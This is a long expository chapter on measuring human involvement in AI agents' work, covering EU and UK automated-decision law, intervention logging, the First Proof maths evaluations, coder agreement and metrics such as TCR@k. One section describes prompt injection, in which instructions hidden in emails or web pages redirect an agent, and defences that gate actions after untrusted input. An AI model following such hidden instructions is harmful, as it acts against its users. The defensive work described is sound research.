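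The EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score to decide whether to make a contract. The Court treated the score as a decision because the German court had found that, in practice, a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases" (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

The Court also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's final act counted, SCHUFA could treat its score as mere preparation and avoid Article 22, as the passage quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* shows. The applicant would then have no right to learn from SCHUFA how it calculated the score, and the bank might not know. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it.

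The Court looked at how closely the outcome followed the score, so a formal human decision at the end was not enough to keep the score outside Article 22. This is a better test than counting approvals, but a loan officer may refuse almost everyone with a low score either out of habit or because careful checks nearly always confirm the score. The Court did not set a percentage, and a percentage alone could not distinguish habit from careful checking. Giving loan officers some deliberately altered scores would show which it was, as the coin flips did with the analysts.

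### "Meaningful human involvement" in the UK

The UK has since put the human part of the test into legislation. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if it had "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, meaning automated predictions about a person. Under the Act, ministers can also specify by regulation whether particular kinds of case have meaningful human involvement.

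A finding that nobody was meaningfully involved in a decision now has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes how the UK went from generally banning automated decisions, with exceptions, to allowing them with safeguards. The change took effect on 5 February 2026. Organisations must tell people about these decisions and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

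The Act doesn't define "meaningful", so its interpretation depends largely on the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). In March 2026, the ICO published draft guidance for consultation, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*. The law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later in the year, followed by a statutory code of practice. According to an article on the legal directory Chambers, employers who use automated tools in recruitment must ensure that a person is actively and genuinely involved, can influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority to change it. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, adds that the reviewer must be competent and that a token gesture is not enough.

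By these standards, the tester who clicks "allow" on the fifty-first request without reading it is not meaningfully involved, nor is a person who reviews decisions only after the letters have gone out. The standards are harder to apply in practice, and the ICO's draft impact assessment of May 2026 cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful involvement inconsistently.

"Meaningful involvement" and "help needed" can also lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a loan officer with full authority to overrule the software studies 100 applications carefully and agrees with it every time. The officer was meaningfully involved in all 100 decisions, but the software needed no help, because automatically accepting its decisions would have produced the same results. If an untrained clerk instead overrules the software at random in 10 cases, the clerk changes the results, but the involvement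 would hardly count as competent.

The difference comes from each law's purpose. Data protection law protects the applicant, who has an interest in a careful review even when it confirms the software's answer. A rule that restricts autonomous systems usually addresses what the system could do without review. If a regulator borrowed "meaningful human involvement" to decide which systems are passive, the same agent could be passive at a bank where staff review its answers carefully and autonomous at a bank where they approve them without checking.

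## Recording interventions so that others can check them

People who were not present at a run often have to decide later whether a click followed careful review or was just habit, and whether a reply was a clarification or a hint. A log line such as "14:32, operator assisted" doesn't help them decide. A usable entry records the time, who acted, whether the agent or the person initiated the intervention, the exact words or commands, what changed, how long the intervention took, and its class. The table below shows an entry for the point in the data-analysis example where the researcher mentions the regional weighting.

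| Field | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Run and time | Run 7, 14:32:10, about three hours after the start |
| Who acted | Researcher B, a statistician who has read the economists' code |
| Who began it | The researcher (the agent had not asked anything) |
| Exact words or commands | "The economists weighted the responses by region." |
| State before | Saved state 41; the draft table matched 3 of the 12 published estimates |
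| What changed | The agent opened the footnote on weighting, added weights to its code and reran it; the new table matched all 12 |
| Time taken | 4 minutes for the researcher; the agent did not wait |
| Class | Hint (first coder), hint (second coder) |

The exact words of an intervention are the most important part of the record, because a reader who doubts how it was classified can use them to check whether the human's answer could have been in the instructions without doing part of the work. A summary such as "reminded the agent about the paper" could describe anything from "keep going" to the full text of the footnote, so a reader who has only the summary has to trust whoever wrote it.

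The entry also records what the researcher knew, since only someone who has seen the solution can leak it. Who began the exchange matters because an agent that asks has noticed that something is missing, whereas an unprompted remark depends on when the researcher decided to step in.

"What changed" should list only what anyone could observe, such as the agent's next actions and the files it altered. This list can't show that the remark caused the success, because the agent might have opened the footnote anyway. The entry therefore includes a saved state, so an evaluator can replay the run from there without the remark.

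Some logs record who is in control instead of what people say. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026), a study of people who work alongside web-browsing agents, treats each unbroken stretch of human steps as one intervention. It also measures whether the agent gets control back. This is worth recording because if the researcher takes over and finishes the table, the agent has not completed the task. But such a log could miss the remark about weighting, since the researcher never took control.

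### What software can record and what depends on honesty

Software should automatically record whatever passes through it, because people forget things and round off times. It can't record why somebody acted or what happened outside it.

| Act | What software can record | What only the people involved know |
|---|---|---|
| Reply or hint | The words and the time | Whether a colleague who had seen the solution suggested them |
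| Approval | The proposed action, the reply and the seconds between them | Whether the person read the proposal |
| Restart | The time, the error message and the files left on the machine | Whether the person was reacting to the crash or to a run that was going badly |
| Environment repair | The files before and after | Whether the person meant to make the task easier |
| Selection among outputs | Every output produced on that system | Which outputs the person compared, and what they knew about the right answer |

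Reporting of selection among outputs depends most on the researcher's honesty, because the selection happens after the agent has stopped and leaves no trace in the log of the chosen run. If a researcher runs the data analysis five times and submits the most plausible table, the log of that run can be accurate and show no interventions, because the evidence of selection is in the four discarded runs.

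An evaluator can reduce the dependence on honesty by announcing, before the first run, how many runs there will be and which one counts. Sending every output straight to the scorer also works, because the researcher then can't choose among them. The model provider's bill is a useful cross-check, since five runs cost roughly five times as much as one, but it won't include runs on another account. If a checking program picks the table without human involvement, the choice is part of the agent's own work and not an intervention.

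When people choose among runs, the report should give the success rate for all runs next to the rate for the chosen ones. The difference between the two rates is the contribution of the person's choice.

### First Proof: a rule that nobody enforced

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, had a rule about human help but no common log for recording it. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published a first batch of ten questions from their own unpublished research on 5 February 2026 and kept the answers encrypted until 13 February. They wanted to know whether AI systems could solve such problems "without an expert in the loop". Under the rule, an AI system could not rely on people "for any mathematical idea or content", or for help in isolating the core of a problem.

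Participants ran the tests themselves. The organisers invited them to share complete transcripts but did not require it, and set no formal grading scheme. In their own earlier tests, the organisers had run public models once on each problem, with no follow-up messages. Only the proofs for problems 9 and 10 were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*. Abouzaid and colleagues expected that they could have got better answers by interacting with the models.

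OpenAI tried all ten problems with a model that was still in training, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes several kinds of human involvement. Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. After experts commented on some proofs, staff asked the model to expand or clarify parts of them. They also arranged an exchange between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style. For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts.

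*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of Google DeepMind's mathematics agent Aletheia, which had earlier worked through the Erdős problems. The team reports pasting in the problem statements unchanged and running two versions of the agent, each with a different underlying model. They then used a fixed prompt to have Gemini 3 Deep Think check each answer and write up the correct ones as papers. This step rejected one answer to problem 3 and revised answers to problems 5 and 7. Nobody asked the agent to explain anything, even when the team did not understand a step.

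| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Help during the runs | Suggested retries, and requests for clarification after expert feedback | None |
| Selection among outputs | Best of a few attempts on some problems | Best of two on every problem that the agents answered |
| Published record | All ten attempts, plus examples of prompts | Raw prompts and outputs |
| Problems probably solved | 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10 | 2, 5, 7, 8, 9 and 10 |

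OpenAI first thought its proof for problem 2 was also likely to be right, but withdrew that assessment after reading the official commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Five of the seven experts consulted on DeepMind's answer to problem 8 rated the proof correct. The experts agreed on the mathematics but differed on whether a proof with so little detail was publishable after minor revisions.

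The scores of five and six are not comparable because the two companies gave different help. OpenAI's suggestions to retry a strategy were hints, because a person judged which of the model's own strategies deserved another try. The requests for clarification are harder to classify, because a request like "Please justify step 3" contains no mathematics but still shows the model where an expert found a weak point.

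The two teams also described autonomy differently. OpenAI wrote of "limited human supervision" rather than calling its results autonomous, and acknowledged that the process was not as clean as a controlled evaluation should be. Feng and colleagues thought a proof could still be autonomous if a reviewer asks about a technical point and the AI system elaborates, provided that the team publishes the full transcript and observers agree that the reviewer contributed no mathematical ideas. But they noted that on problems this hard, only an expert can tell which points to ask about. For their own entry, they chose the strictest interpretation, allowing "absolutely no human intervention" while the agents produced the solutions.

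That reading does not cover the team's later choice of a preferred solution for each problem, which the team admitted drew on its own expertise. One version of Aletheia solved four problems and the other five. Both solved problems 2, 9 and 10, but on problems 5, 7 and 8 only one of the two answers was right. Choosing at random would have given 4.5 correct answers on average, so the team's choices added about 1.5 correct answers out of ten. Feng and colleagues thought the rules allowed selection, though they called it a potentially huge advantage that has little to do with the AI's ability.

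OpenAI's entry is much harder to correct in this way. The company published examples instead of transcripts. These were written afterwards and "aim to simulate" its staff's interactions with the model, so readers can't tell whether a suggestion to retry problem 6 was a single word or an outline of the proof, or how many attempts staff discarded. *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI*, on the blog Silicon Reckoner, argues that the suggestions broke the project's rules. This seems right, but without the transcripts nobody can say which of the five solutions depended on them.

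DeepMind's record was better but not perfect. The team emailed its solutions to the organisers less than an hour before the deadline, which showed that the proofs existed by then, but not how the team had obtained them. Because one file was mislabelled, the team sent one agent's answer to problem 10 in place of the other's. Somebody also has to check a log against the files to catch errors like this.

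### When the organisers run the tests

For the second batch, the organisers decided that the only way to be sure about prompts and human involvement was to run every test themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the procedure:

1. Each team handed over its software, which could call only publicly available models.
2. The organisers started a fresh cloud computer for each system and copied the software and the ten problems onto it.
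3. The system had one attempt, with no further interaction and a limit of 24 hours.
4. The organisers collected the solutions and logs and shut the computer down.
5. Expert referees graded the solutions without knowing which system had written them.

The systems had to log the tokens they read and wrote, including reasoning tokens, and the organisers could publish the logs, code and solutions. Two or three referees graded each solution, which passed if the final verdict was "essentially flawless" or "minor revisions".

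| System | Built by | Problems passed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | ETH Zurich and Aarhus University | 6 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness | UCLA | 5 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 5 | $117 |
| Momus | Princeton | 1 | $1,014 |

Together, the four systems solved seven of the ten problems. The organisers rated the systems' autonomy "near-guaranteed", compared with "not verified" for the first batch. People still shaped the results beforehand, since the teams wrote the software and OpenAI supplied the prompt for its model. Afterwards, the organisers tried to fix minor formatting errors that stopped a solution from compiling. But nobody could suggest a strategy during a run or choose among finished proofs.

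Technical failures were the weak point. On problem 6, OpenAI's servers returned errors for longer than ProofCouncil's software would wait, so ProofCouncil produced no answer and the organisers left the result blank. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to the same problem came from a separate retry, and the referees found it essentially flawless. Abouzaid and colleagues recognise that ProofCouncil would probably have scored seven if it had also had a retry. ChatGPT would have scored four without its retry. Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*, therefore put the best result at "six or seven".

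The difference may have had a practical reason, since ChatGPT answered each problem in a single query, which is easy to repeat, while ProofCouncil's run had taken almost 23 of its 24 hours. Still, a rule for retries set before the tests would have prevented the ambiguity. The organisers disclosed the retry in a footnote but did not record how long it took. The Princeton team also reported that an unforeseen fault had corrupted at least four of its system's calls to the model, and the referees graded the resulting solutions as they stood.

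The test required public models, which excluded unreleased systems like the one OpenAI had used in February, so the most reliable logs may not cover the most capable agents. A regulator could run the same procedure on a developer's private model and keep the logs confidential, but then the public could not check them.

The third batch, in October 2026, again allowed no human input. First Proof (2026) reported that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten new problems and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Systems now lost points for wrong answers, so they gained by withholding doubtful proofs. This meant they had to do some of the filtering that people had done in February. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's entry, Siege, submitted answers to only five problems and got three right.

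### Human–AI interaction cards

Most research doesn't take place on an organiser's computer, so people have to document their own involvement. In *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, Feng and colleagues propose doing this with a human–AI interaction card, a short table that lists, in order, what the people asked or did and what the AI system produced, with a link to the raw prompts and outputs.

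One of their cards covers a paper on eigenweights, constants that arise in a branch of number theory. A person asked Aletheia to calculate them for one family of mathematical groups, then a second and a third, and each time it gave a fully correct solution. Another covers a paper on independent sets, collections of points in a network with no two directly connected. Gemini Deep Think solved the first question outright. For a harder one, Aletheia supplied an outline with the crucial ideas, and two mathematicians worked out the proof.

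Feng and colleagues also sort results into three classes of autonomy:

| Class | Who produced the core mathematics | Example |
|---|---|---|
| H, primarily human | People, with minor or auxiliary help from AI | A paper on decision processes, for which Aletheia improved one bound |
| C, collaboration | Both, each in an essential way | The paper on independent sets |
| A, essentially autonomous | AI, without essential human intervention | The paper on eigenweights |

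A result belongs in class H if a conversation with an AI system leads a mathematician to an idea but the system contributes no mathematics, even if the research would not have happened without the conversation. Class A allows some human work, and includes the Erdős problem solutions in which people corrected minor inaccuracies.

The boundaries between the classes are debatable. The paper on decision processes is in class H partly because its human authors "could have supplied those parts themselves", yet Aletheia found a better bound than any of the mathematicians had, including the one who first solved the problem. The classes also describe the finished paper, not what the agent can do, so a paper can be in class H because people did most of the work, even if the agent could have done more of it alone.

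A card is easier to read than a full log because it leaves a lot out. It has no times or durations, and it doesn't show what the people involved knew. It may also omit how people chose among outputs. DeepMind's card for the first batch of First Proof has two human entries, the pasted problems and the fixed prompt, but none for the choice of preferred solutions, which the team disclosed elsewhere in its paper. In another case, other models received the same harder question about independent sets, but the mathematicians found only Aletheia's output useful. That fact is in a footnote but not on the card.

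Failed attempts are missing too. The eigenweights paper grew out of a wider test on research problems, and the AI made no progress alone on most of them. A reader who sees only the cards for successful papers can't work out how often the agent succeeds. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe such announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator". They instead fixed a list of 68 open Erdős problems in advance and ran five AI systems on all of them without human guidance, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3 per cent and the other four solved none.

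For classes C and A, Feng and colleagues suggest publishing at least the most important prompts and outputs. This leaves researchers to decide which ones are important, and they often fall short of even this standard. Only ten of the 372 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with the prompts used (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026, *On mass-produced math*). About 42 per cent of the results came with a complete formal proof that a computer can check. Such a proof can establish that a result is correct, but it doesn't show how much people helped to find it.

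### Whether two people would write the same log

Even a complete log reflects judgments about how to classify each entry and, when people step in without being asked, about when to do so.

Researchers usually measure agreement between two coders with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha is interpreted similarly and works for three or more coders.

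In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing*, Modgil (2026) gave three trained annotators the record of an AI agent fixing a software bug in 56 actions. Each marked the points where they thought someone should have made the agent pause, reflect or clarify what it was confused about. They used the same written instructions and did not see each other's answers. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, but no action was flagged by all three. Their agreement on where to intervene was barely above chance (alpha = 0.047).

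The two annotators who agreed best gave the same verdict on 48 of the 56 actions, or 86 per cent. Interventions were rare and both annotators left most actions unflagged, so at the rates they flagged actions they would have agreed on 78 per cent by chance. Kappa is therefore only 0.35. Agreement on the type of intervention was also poor, with an alpha of 0.23 for "reflect" and below zero for "clarify".

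These figures come from one run and three annotators, so they could easily change with more data. One annotator also had to start again after flagging 53 of the 56 actions, apparently because the instructions were unclear. But if each annotator had supervised the agent and stepped in at every point they flagged, the same behaviour would have led to very different logs. The number of unprompted interventions therefore depends partly on who is supervising. The number of questions from the agent is less affected, because the agent decides when to ask.

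*DelegationBench* (2026) found better but still limited agreement about when an agent should act without checking first. Three annotators labelled 156 scenarios by whether the agent should act, ask, request something or refuse. Agreement (alpha) was 0.54 for the choice between acting and not acting, and 0.44 for all four labels.

Classifying an intervention that has already happened should be easier than deciding when to intervene, and explicit rules seem to help. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), a person and a rule-based overseer judged the same 60 agent episodes. They agreed on whether to intervene with a kappa of 0.90, and when both intervened, they chose the same type in 28 of 30 cases. Broad classes are also more reliable than fine ones. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), three AI models coded records of agents' work with the same scheme and agreed well on the general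 type of action, but less well on the details.

If only one person has coded a log, readers can't tell how many interventions another person would classify differently, and a few differences can change the result. Suppose the agent reproduces the economists' table in 16 of 20 runs, and a researcher answered a question in 6 of those 16. The first coder classes all six replies as clarifying answers and reports an 80 per cent success rate without hints. A second coder thinks three of the replies revealed part of the solution, which lowers the rate to 65 per cent. If the required rate is 75 per cent, whether the agent meets it depends on who coded the log.

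A second person should classify at least a sample of the entries without seeing the first person's classifications or the scores. If the two people disagree, the report can give the result under both readings. If a regulator needs a single figure, a third person can decide between them using the exact words recorded.

Coders also make mistakes, and correcting those mistakes is another opportunity to improve a result. In a second comparison in *Human Interventions as Labels*, the annotator had pressed the wrong key for three of 60 verdicts, and correcting them raised kappa from 0.79 to 0.92. The researchers reported both values and kept a record of the changes. An evaluator who reclassifies a log entry should do the same.

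## Turning intervention records into a rate

To turn an intervention log into a rate, an evaluator has to decide what counts as one intervention, what to divide the total by, and which runs to include. Any of these choices can reverse the ranking of two agents, so the evaluator has to report all three.

### Where one intervention ends

Suppose the researcher notices the agent is analysing the wrong survey year. The researcher pauses the agent, corrects the year in the code, deletes the old results, reruns the code and hands back control. A list of commands would show several human actions, but together they make one correction.

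Ou, Huq and colleagues (2025) present *CowPilot*, a browser extension that lets a person and an agent share a task on a website. The agent proposes each step and carries it out within five seconds unless the person objects. The person can also pause the agent, do some of the work and then press a button to let it resume. They count each such takeover as one intervention.

Ou and colleagues tried this on 27 web tasks, with three of the researchers acting as users. The two models they used are now old, but the results clearly show how much the rate depends on the unit.

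| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate alone | 48% | 4% |
| Success rate with a person | 95% | 81% |
| Interventions per task | 0.73 | 1.15 |
| Human steps per task | 1.14 | 4.15 |
| Agent steps per task | 6.36 | 4.77 |
| Human share of steps | 15.2% | 46.5% |
| Tasks that the agent itself finished | 52% | 5% |

Llama needed about 60 per cent more interventions than GPT-4o but more than three and a half times as many human steps, because the average takeover lasted 3.6 steps with Llama and 1.6 with GPT-4o. Llama's 81 per cent success rate with about one intervention per task is therefore badly misleading on its own. The same people succeeded in 89 per cent of the tasks without an agent, and with Llama they nearly always had to finish the task themselves.

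Conversations need a similar rule. An agent might ask which survey year to use, then ask whether the researcher's reply means the spring or the autumn survey. An evaluator could count this exchange as one intervention or two. To match CowPilot's rule, the evaluator would count everything between two stretches of the agent's own work as one intervention. Whichever rule the evaluator picks, the log should list each act separately so that others can recount using a different rule.

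### Five ways to divide the same record

In a hypothetical run of the data analysis, the agent works for 4 hours and takes 190 steps, including 20 consequential decisions, such as which respondents to exclude. People intervene 8 times, for a total of 40 minutes. They approve an action at each of 5 gates, answer a question, give a hint and once take over for 10 steps to correct the code. This record gives five quite different figures.

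| Measure | Calculation | Result | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventions per task | interventions ÷ tasks | 8 per task | How much each intervention contributed, and how large the task was |
| Interventions per hour | interventions ÷ hours the agent worked | 2 per hour | How much the agent got done in an hour |
| Human minutes per task | minutes people spent ÷ tasks | 40 minutes | Whether those minutes affected the result |
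| Human share of steps | human steps ÷ all steps | 5% | Advice, approvals and time spent watching |
| Mandatory gate rate | mandatory gates ÷ consequential decisions | 25% | All help that people give outside the gates |

The hourly rate is flawed because it favors slow agents. If another agent needed the same 8 interventions but took 16 hours, its rate would be 0.5 per hour instead of 2. An evaluator also has to exclude the time an agent spends waiting for people. Otherwise, a researcher who takes all night to reply will make the agent look more autonomous.

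Dividing by tasks avoids this problem but treats a ten-minute task like a week-long one. A possible compromise is to divide by the time an expert would need for the task. If an expert would take 16 hours over the data analysis, both agents needed 0.5 interventions per expert-hour. But expert times are uncertain. METR, which measures them for its time horizons, estimated in January 2026 that averaging them with the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would make them about 25 per cent longer. That would lower the intervention rate by a fifth without any change in the agent.

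The human share of steps falls when the agent wastes steps. An agent that opens the same file fifty times before the researcher corrects it has a lower human share than one that gets the same correction right away. The measure also leaves out supervision. In CowPilot, a person who watches a proposed step for five seconds and lets it go ahead counts as taking no step, so GPT-4o's 6.36 steps per task could include up to about half a minute of human attention that is not counted in the 15.2 per cent human share.

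### Human minutes

For a company that pays people to supervise agents, minutes of human time are probably the most useful measure, but the company can't calculate them from the number of interventions alone. METR warned in January 2026 that an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complex ways, so each intervention will take more work. Suppose a new version of the agent needs 4 interventions in the data analysis instead of 8, but each takes 12 minutes instead of 5. The intervention rate halves, but the human time rises from 40 minutes to 48.

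This seems likely to happen often. As agents improve, they stop making the mistakes that people can fix in seconds, such as a misspelt file name. The remaining mistakes may be buried in hundreds of lines of code that the researcher has to understand before correcting anything.

METR's list of what to measure includes the time people spend writing prompts, waiting for the agent, checking its output and writing code by hand. METR notes that measuring this time requires detailed records, such as screen recordings or logs from the programming software. A log of interventions alone would omit most of the checking, because a researcher who reads the agent's code for an hour and finds nothing wrong has not intervened.

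Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. By August 2026, agents in interactive use at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. At that ratio, an employee who only supervised would have ten minutes to check each hour of an agent's work.

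Wilmers and colleagues also describe employees turning to "meta-work", such as monitoring chains of agents and building tools that show what agents are doing. This work supports thousands of runs at once. An evaluator who counts only the minutes people spend on each run will leave it out, and one who divides it equally among all runs will assign as much of it to a routine file search as to a difficult analysis.

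Minutes also depend on who is helping, since an expert might spot the missing weights in one minute and a beginner in thirty. And they measure how long help takes, not how much it contributes. The sentence about regional weighting takes ten seconds to type, while a careful review that changes nothing may take an afternoon. A company choosing software would care about the time spent on review, but a regulator who wants to know what the agent can do alone should care more about the hint on weighting.

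### Mandatory gates per consequential decision

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular LLM Agents*, a survey of AI agents for chemistry, propose a rate that ignores voluntary help:

R = mandatory human gates / consequential decisions

A gate is mandatory if the ordinary work cannot continue until a person acts. Monitoring the agent, inspecting its work afterwards, setting constraints at the start and being able to stop it in an emergency do not count. Counting only mandatory gates, rather than every intervention, prevents a nervous supervisor who interrupts constantly from changing the rate. An evaluator can also work out much of the count from the agent's design before the first run.

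The numerator and denominator have to cover the same decisions. In the run above, 5 gates and 20 consequential decisions give a rate of 25 per cent. If the software also asked permission to read each of 7 files, and the evaluator counted those gates, the rate would be 60 per cent, and with enough trivial gates it would exceed 100 per cent.

Padding the denominator has the opposite effect, because a rate looks smaller when the evaluator divides by every action an agent takes instead of only those that matter. In August 2026, Anthropic's automatic monitor blocked about 0.002 per cent of more than a billion decisions by the company's agents, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. That is more than 20,000 blocked actions in one month. Software did the blocking, so these were not human interventions, but a large denominator would make a human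 intervention rate look small in the same way.

The rate also treats all gates as equally important. Li and colleagues discuss AutoLabs, an agent that writes and corrects laboratory procedures but needs a person to verify them before any instrument runs. If it made 50 consequential decisions before that check, its rate would be 2 per cent, and it would seem almost independent of people. But because of that one check, Li and colleagues place AutoLabs among the computational agents in their four-level classification, rather than among those that run experiments.

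### Success with at most k interventions

All these measures separate the amount of help from the success rate, which makes it easy to look good on one by doing badly on the other. An agent that gives up immediately needs no help. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, combine the two. They define the task completion rate with at most k interventions, or TCR@k, over n tasks:

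TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with at most k interventions each) / n

TCR@0 is the share of tasks that the agent completes with no interventions. TCR@∞ allows any number and is the ordinary success rate that most benchmarks report. If v is the number of interventions on a task, the total load is

load = sum of v over all completed tasks

Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read. One defence is to ask a person before every consequential action. Another is to label data as trusted or untrusted, track where it goes, and ask a person only when an action breaks the security rules. For example, the software might stop an agent from sending a payment if the agent has read an email from a stranger.

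They compared four agents on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. All results below are averages over five repetitions with OpenAI's o3-mini model.

| Agent | When a person must approve | TCR@0 | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Basic-IFC | Only when an action fails the security check | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| Fides | Same, but the software can hide untrusted data from the planning model | 50.1% | 18.8 |
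| Prudentia | Same, and the agent knows the rules and plans around them | 59.1% | about 17 |

The share of tasks completed without approval more than doubled from the top row to the bottom row, although the underlying model was the same. With the newer o4-mini, Prudentia's load was about half that of Fides (19.2 against 36.8), but it completed slightly fewer tasks overall (73.2 per cent against 75.7). On a second benchmark, which involved posting comments and upvoting posts on simulated websites, Prudentia needed no approvals because it could do the tasks without reading untrusted text.

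In these experiments, Kolluri and colleagues counted the actions that would have needed approval and assumed that a person would have said yes, but nobody was asked to approve anything. Under that assumption, each agent could have completed the same tasks with automatic approval, though without the protection against attackers. TCR@∞ is therefore the more relevant number for a regulator who wants to know what a system could do after modest modification, while TCR@0 mostly reflects the security rules.

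#### One endorsement or ten approvals

Kolluri and colleagues give an example in which the number of interventions depends on how the agent asks for permission. A user asks an agent to complete a to-do list of ten items that arrived in an email. The software labels the email as untrusted, so once the agent has read it, each of the ten actions needs approval. The agent can instead ask the user to endorse the email, which means vouching that its contents are safe. The software then relabels the email as trusted, and the agent does all ten tasks without asking again.

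Endorsement reduces the load from 10 to 1, so the task counts as completed at k = 1 instead of only at k = 10. But the agent has done the same work, and the user has arguably given it more authority, since one approval covers ten actions that the user never sees individually. If the email contains a hidden instruction, the user has one chance to notice it instead of ten. The user might even spend more time, because ten clicks at five seconds each take less than a minute, while reading a long email carefully could take several.

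A developer could use this to lower an agent's intervention count without making the agent any more capable. A report should therefore include both the number of interventions and what each one covered. A researcher who clicks "don't ask again" creates the same problem by giving the agent standing permission.

#### Two agents, three rankings

Suppose two agents each attempt the same ten tasks. Agent A completes six unaided, completes one with five interventions and fails three. Agent B completes two unaided, completes seven with one intervention each and fails one.

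| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| TCR@0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| TCR@1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| TCR@5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Load on completed tasks | 5 | 7 |

A completes three times as many tasks as B when nobody is available to help, but B is clearly ahead when someone can step in once per task. A still has the lower load, mainly because it completes fewer of the tasks it would need help with. An agent that failed every task would have a load of zero, so load is meaningless unless it is reported with the success rate.

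Failed runs can reverse the ranking again. Suppose people intervened eight times in each of A's three failures and twice in B's one, none of which counts toward the load. Over all ten tasks, A had 29 interventions and B had 9. Kolluri and colleagues leave out failed runs because their agents often repeated the same blocked action, and a real user would have noticed and stopped them. That is sensible in a simulation where nobody is present, but when real people have spent time on a failed run, leaving it out undercounts their work.

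A company that wants to run an agent overnight should prefer A, and one with staff on hand should prefer B. For a rule about autonomous systems, which agent counts as more autonomous depends on what B's seven interventions were. If they were bare approvals, B could complete nine tasks with automatic approval and would be the more autonomous agent at every value of k. If they were hints, B can do only two tasks alone. A single value of k can't show this difference, so an evaluator should publish the whole curve separately for each kind of intervention. With only ten tasks, the difference between 6 and 9 successes could also easily be chance.

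A further limitation is that TCR@k probably understates what the agent could do under a strict limit if the evaluator calculates it from runs in which people could help as often as they liked. If the researcher answers three questions in a successful run when one answer would have been enough, the run still counts as a failure at k = 1 and k = 2. To find out how much help the agent needs, the evaluator has to impose the limit during the run.

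### Raising involvement until the agent succeeds

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), proposes a test that does impose limits. (This is a different group from the Feng and colleagues who worked on Aletheia.) The paper sorts agents by the role left for the user and suggests that an independent body could certify the highest level an agent operates at.

| Level | User's role | In the data-analysis example |
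|---|---|---|
| L5 | Observer | The researcher can watch the agent or switch it off, but can't help |
| L4 | Approver | The researcher permits important actions and supplies a missing password |
| L3 | Consultant | The researcher also comments on the plan and answers questions about preferences |
| L2 | Collaborator | The researcher also writes some of the code and can take over |
| L1 | Operator | The researcher plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request |

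The numbering runs in the opposite direction from HAS-Bench, where A1 is the agent working alone.

In what they call an assisted evaluation, a user stands by to help when the agent asks. The evaluator first sets a success threshold T and then proceeds as follows:

1. The agent attempts the tasks with no help. If it reaches T, it is at L5.
2. If it falls short, the user starts giving approvals and refusals, as at L4, and the agent tries again.
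3. The user becomes more involved in each further round, until the agent reaches T.
4. The evaluator uses the record of what the user did to assign the level.

The result is an estimate of the help needed, with user roles as the levels of help. Unlike TCR@k, it distinguishes an approval from code that the user wrote. But it does not reflect the number of interventions, so one clarifying answer and fifty consultations would both put the agent at L3. An evaluator could combine the two measures by reporting TCR@k within each role.

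Placing an agent at L1 takes five rounds, and the later rounds take the most human time. If each round consisted of 20 runs of each of 10 tasks, the evaluator would need 1,000 runs. Feng, McDonald and Zhang suggest starting at the level where the evaluator expects the agent to be. The agent then gets less help in the next round if it succeeds and more if it fails. If the first guess is correct, the evaluator needs at most two rounds, one in which the agent reaches the threshold and one at the next level up in which it falls short. They also allow an AI agent to play the user, which takes less human time but brings back the problem of simulated users who reveal too much.

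Stopping at the first success also gives an agent several chances to be placed too high by luck. Suppose the threshold is 80 per cent, each round has 20 runs of one task, and the agent's true success rate is 70 per cent at both L5 and L4. It has about a 24 per cent chance of getting at least 16 successes in each round, and so about a 42 per cent chance of passing at least one of them. More runs would reduce this error, and so would requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to exceed the threshold. Li and colleagues define an agent's level similarly, as the highest one it reaches in at least a stated share of runs, and apply it only to a stated domain of tasks, tools and instruments.

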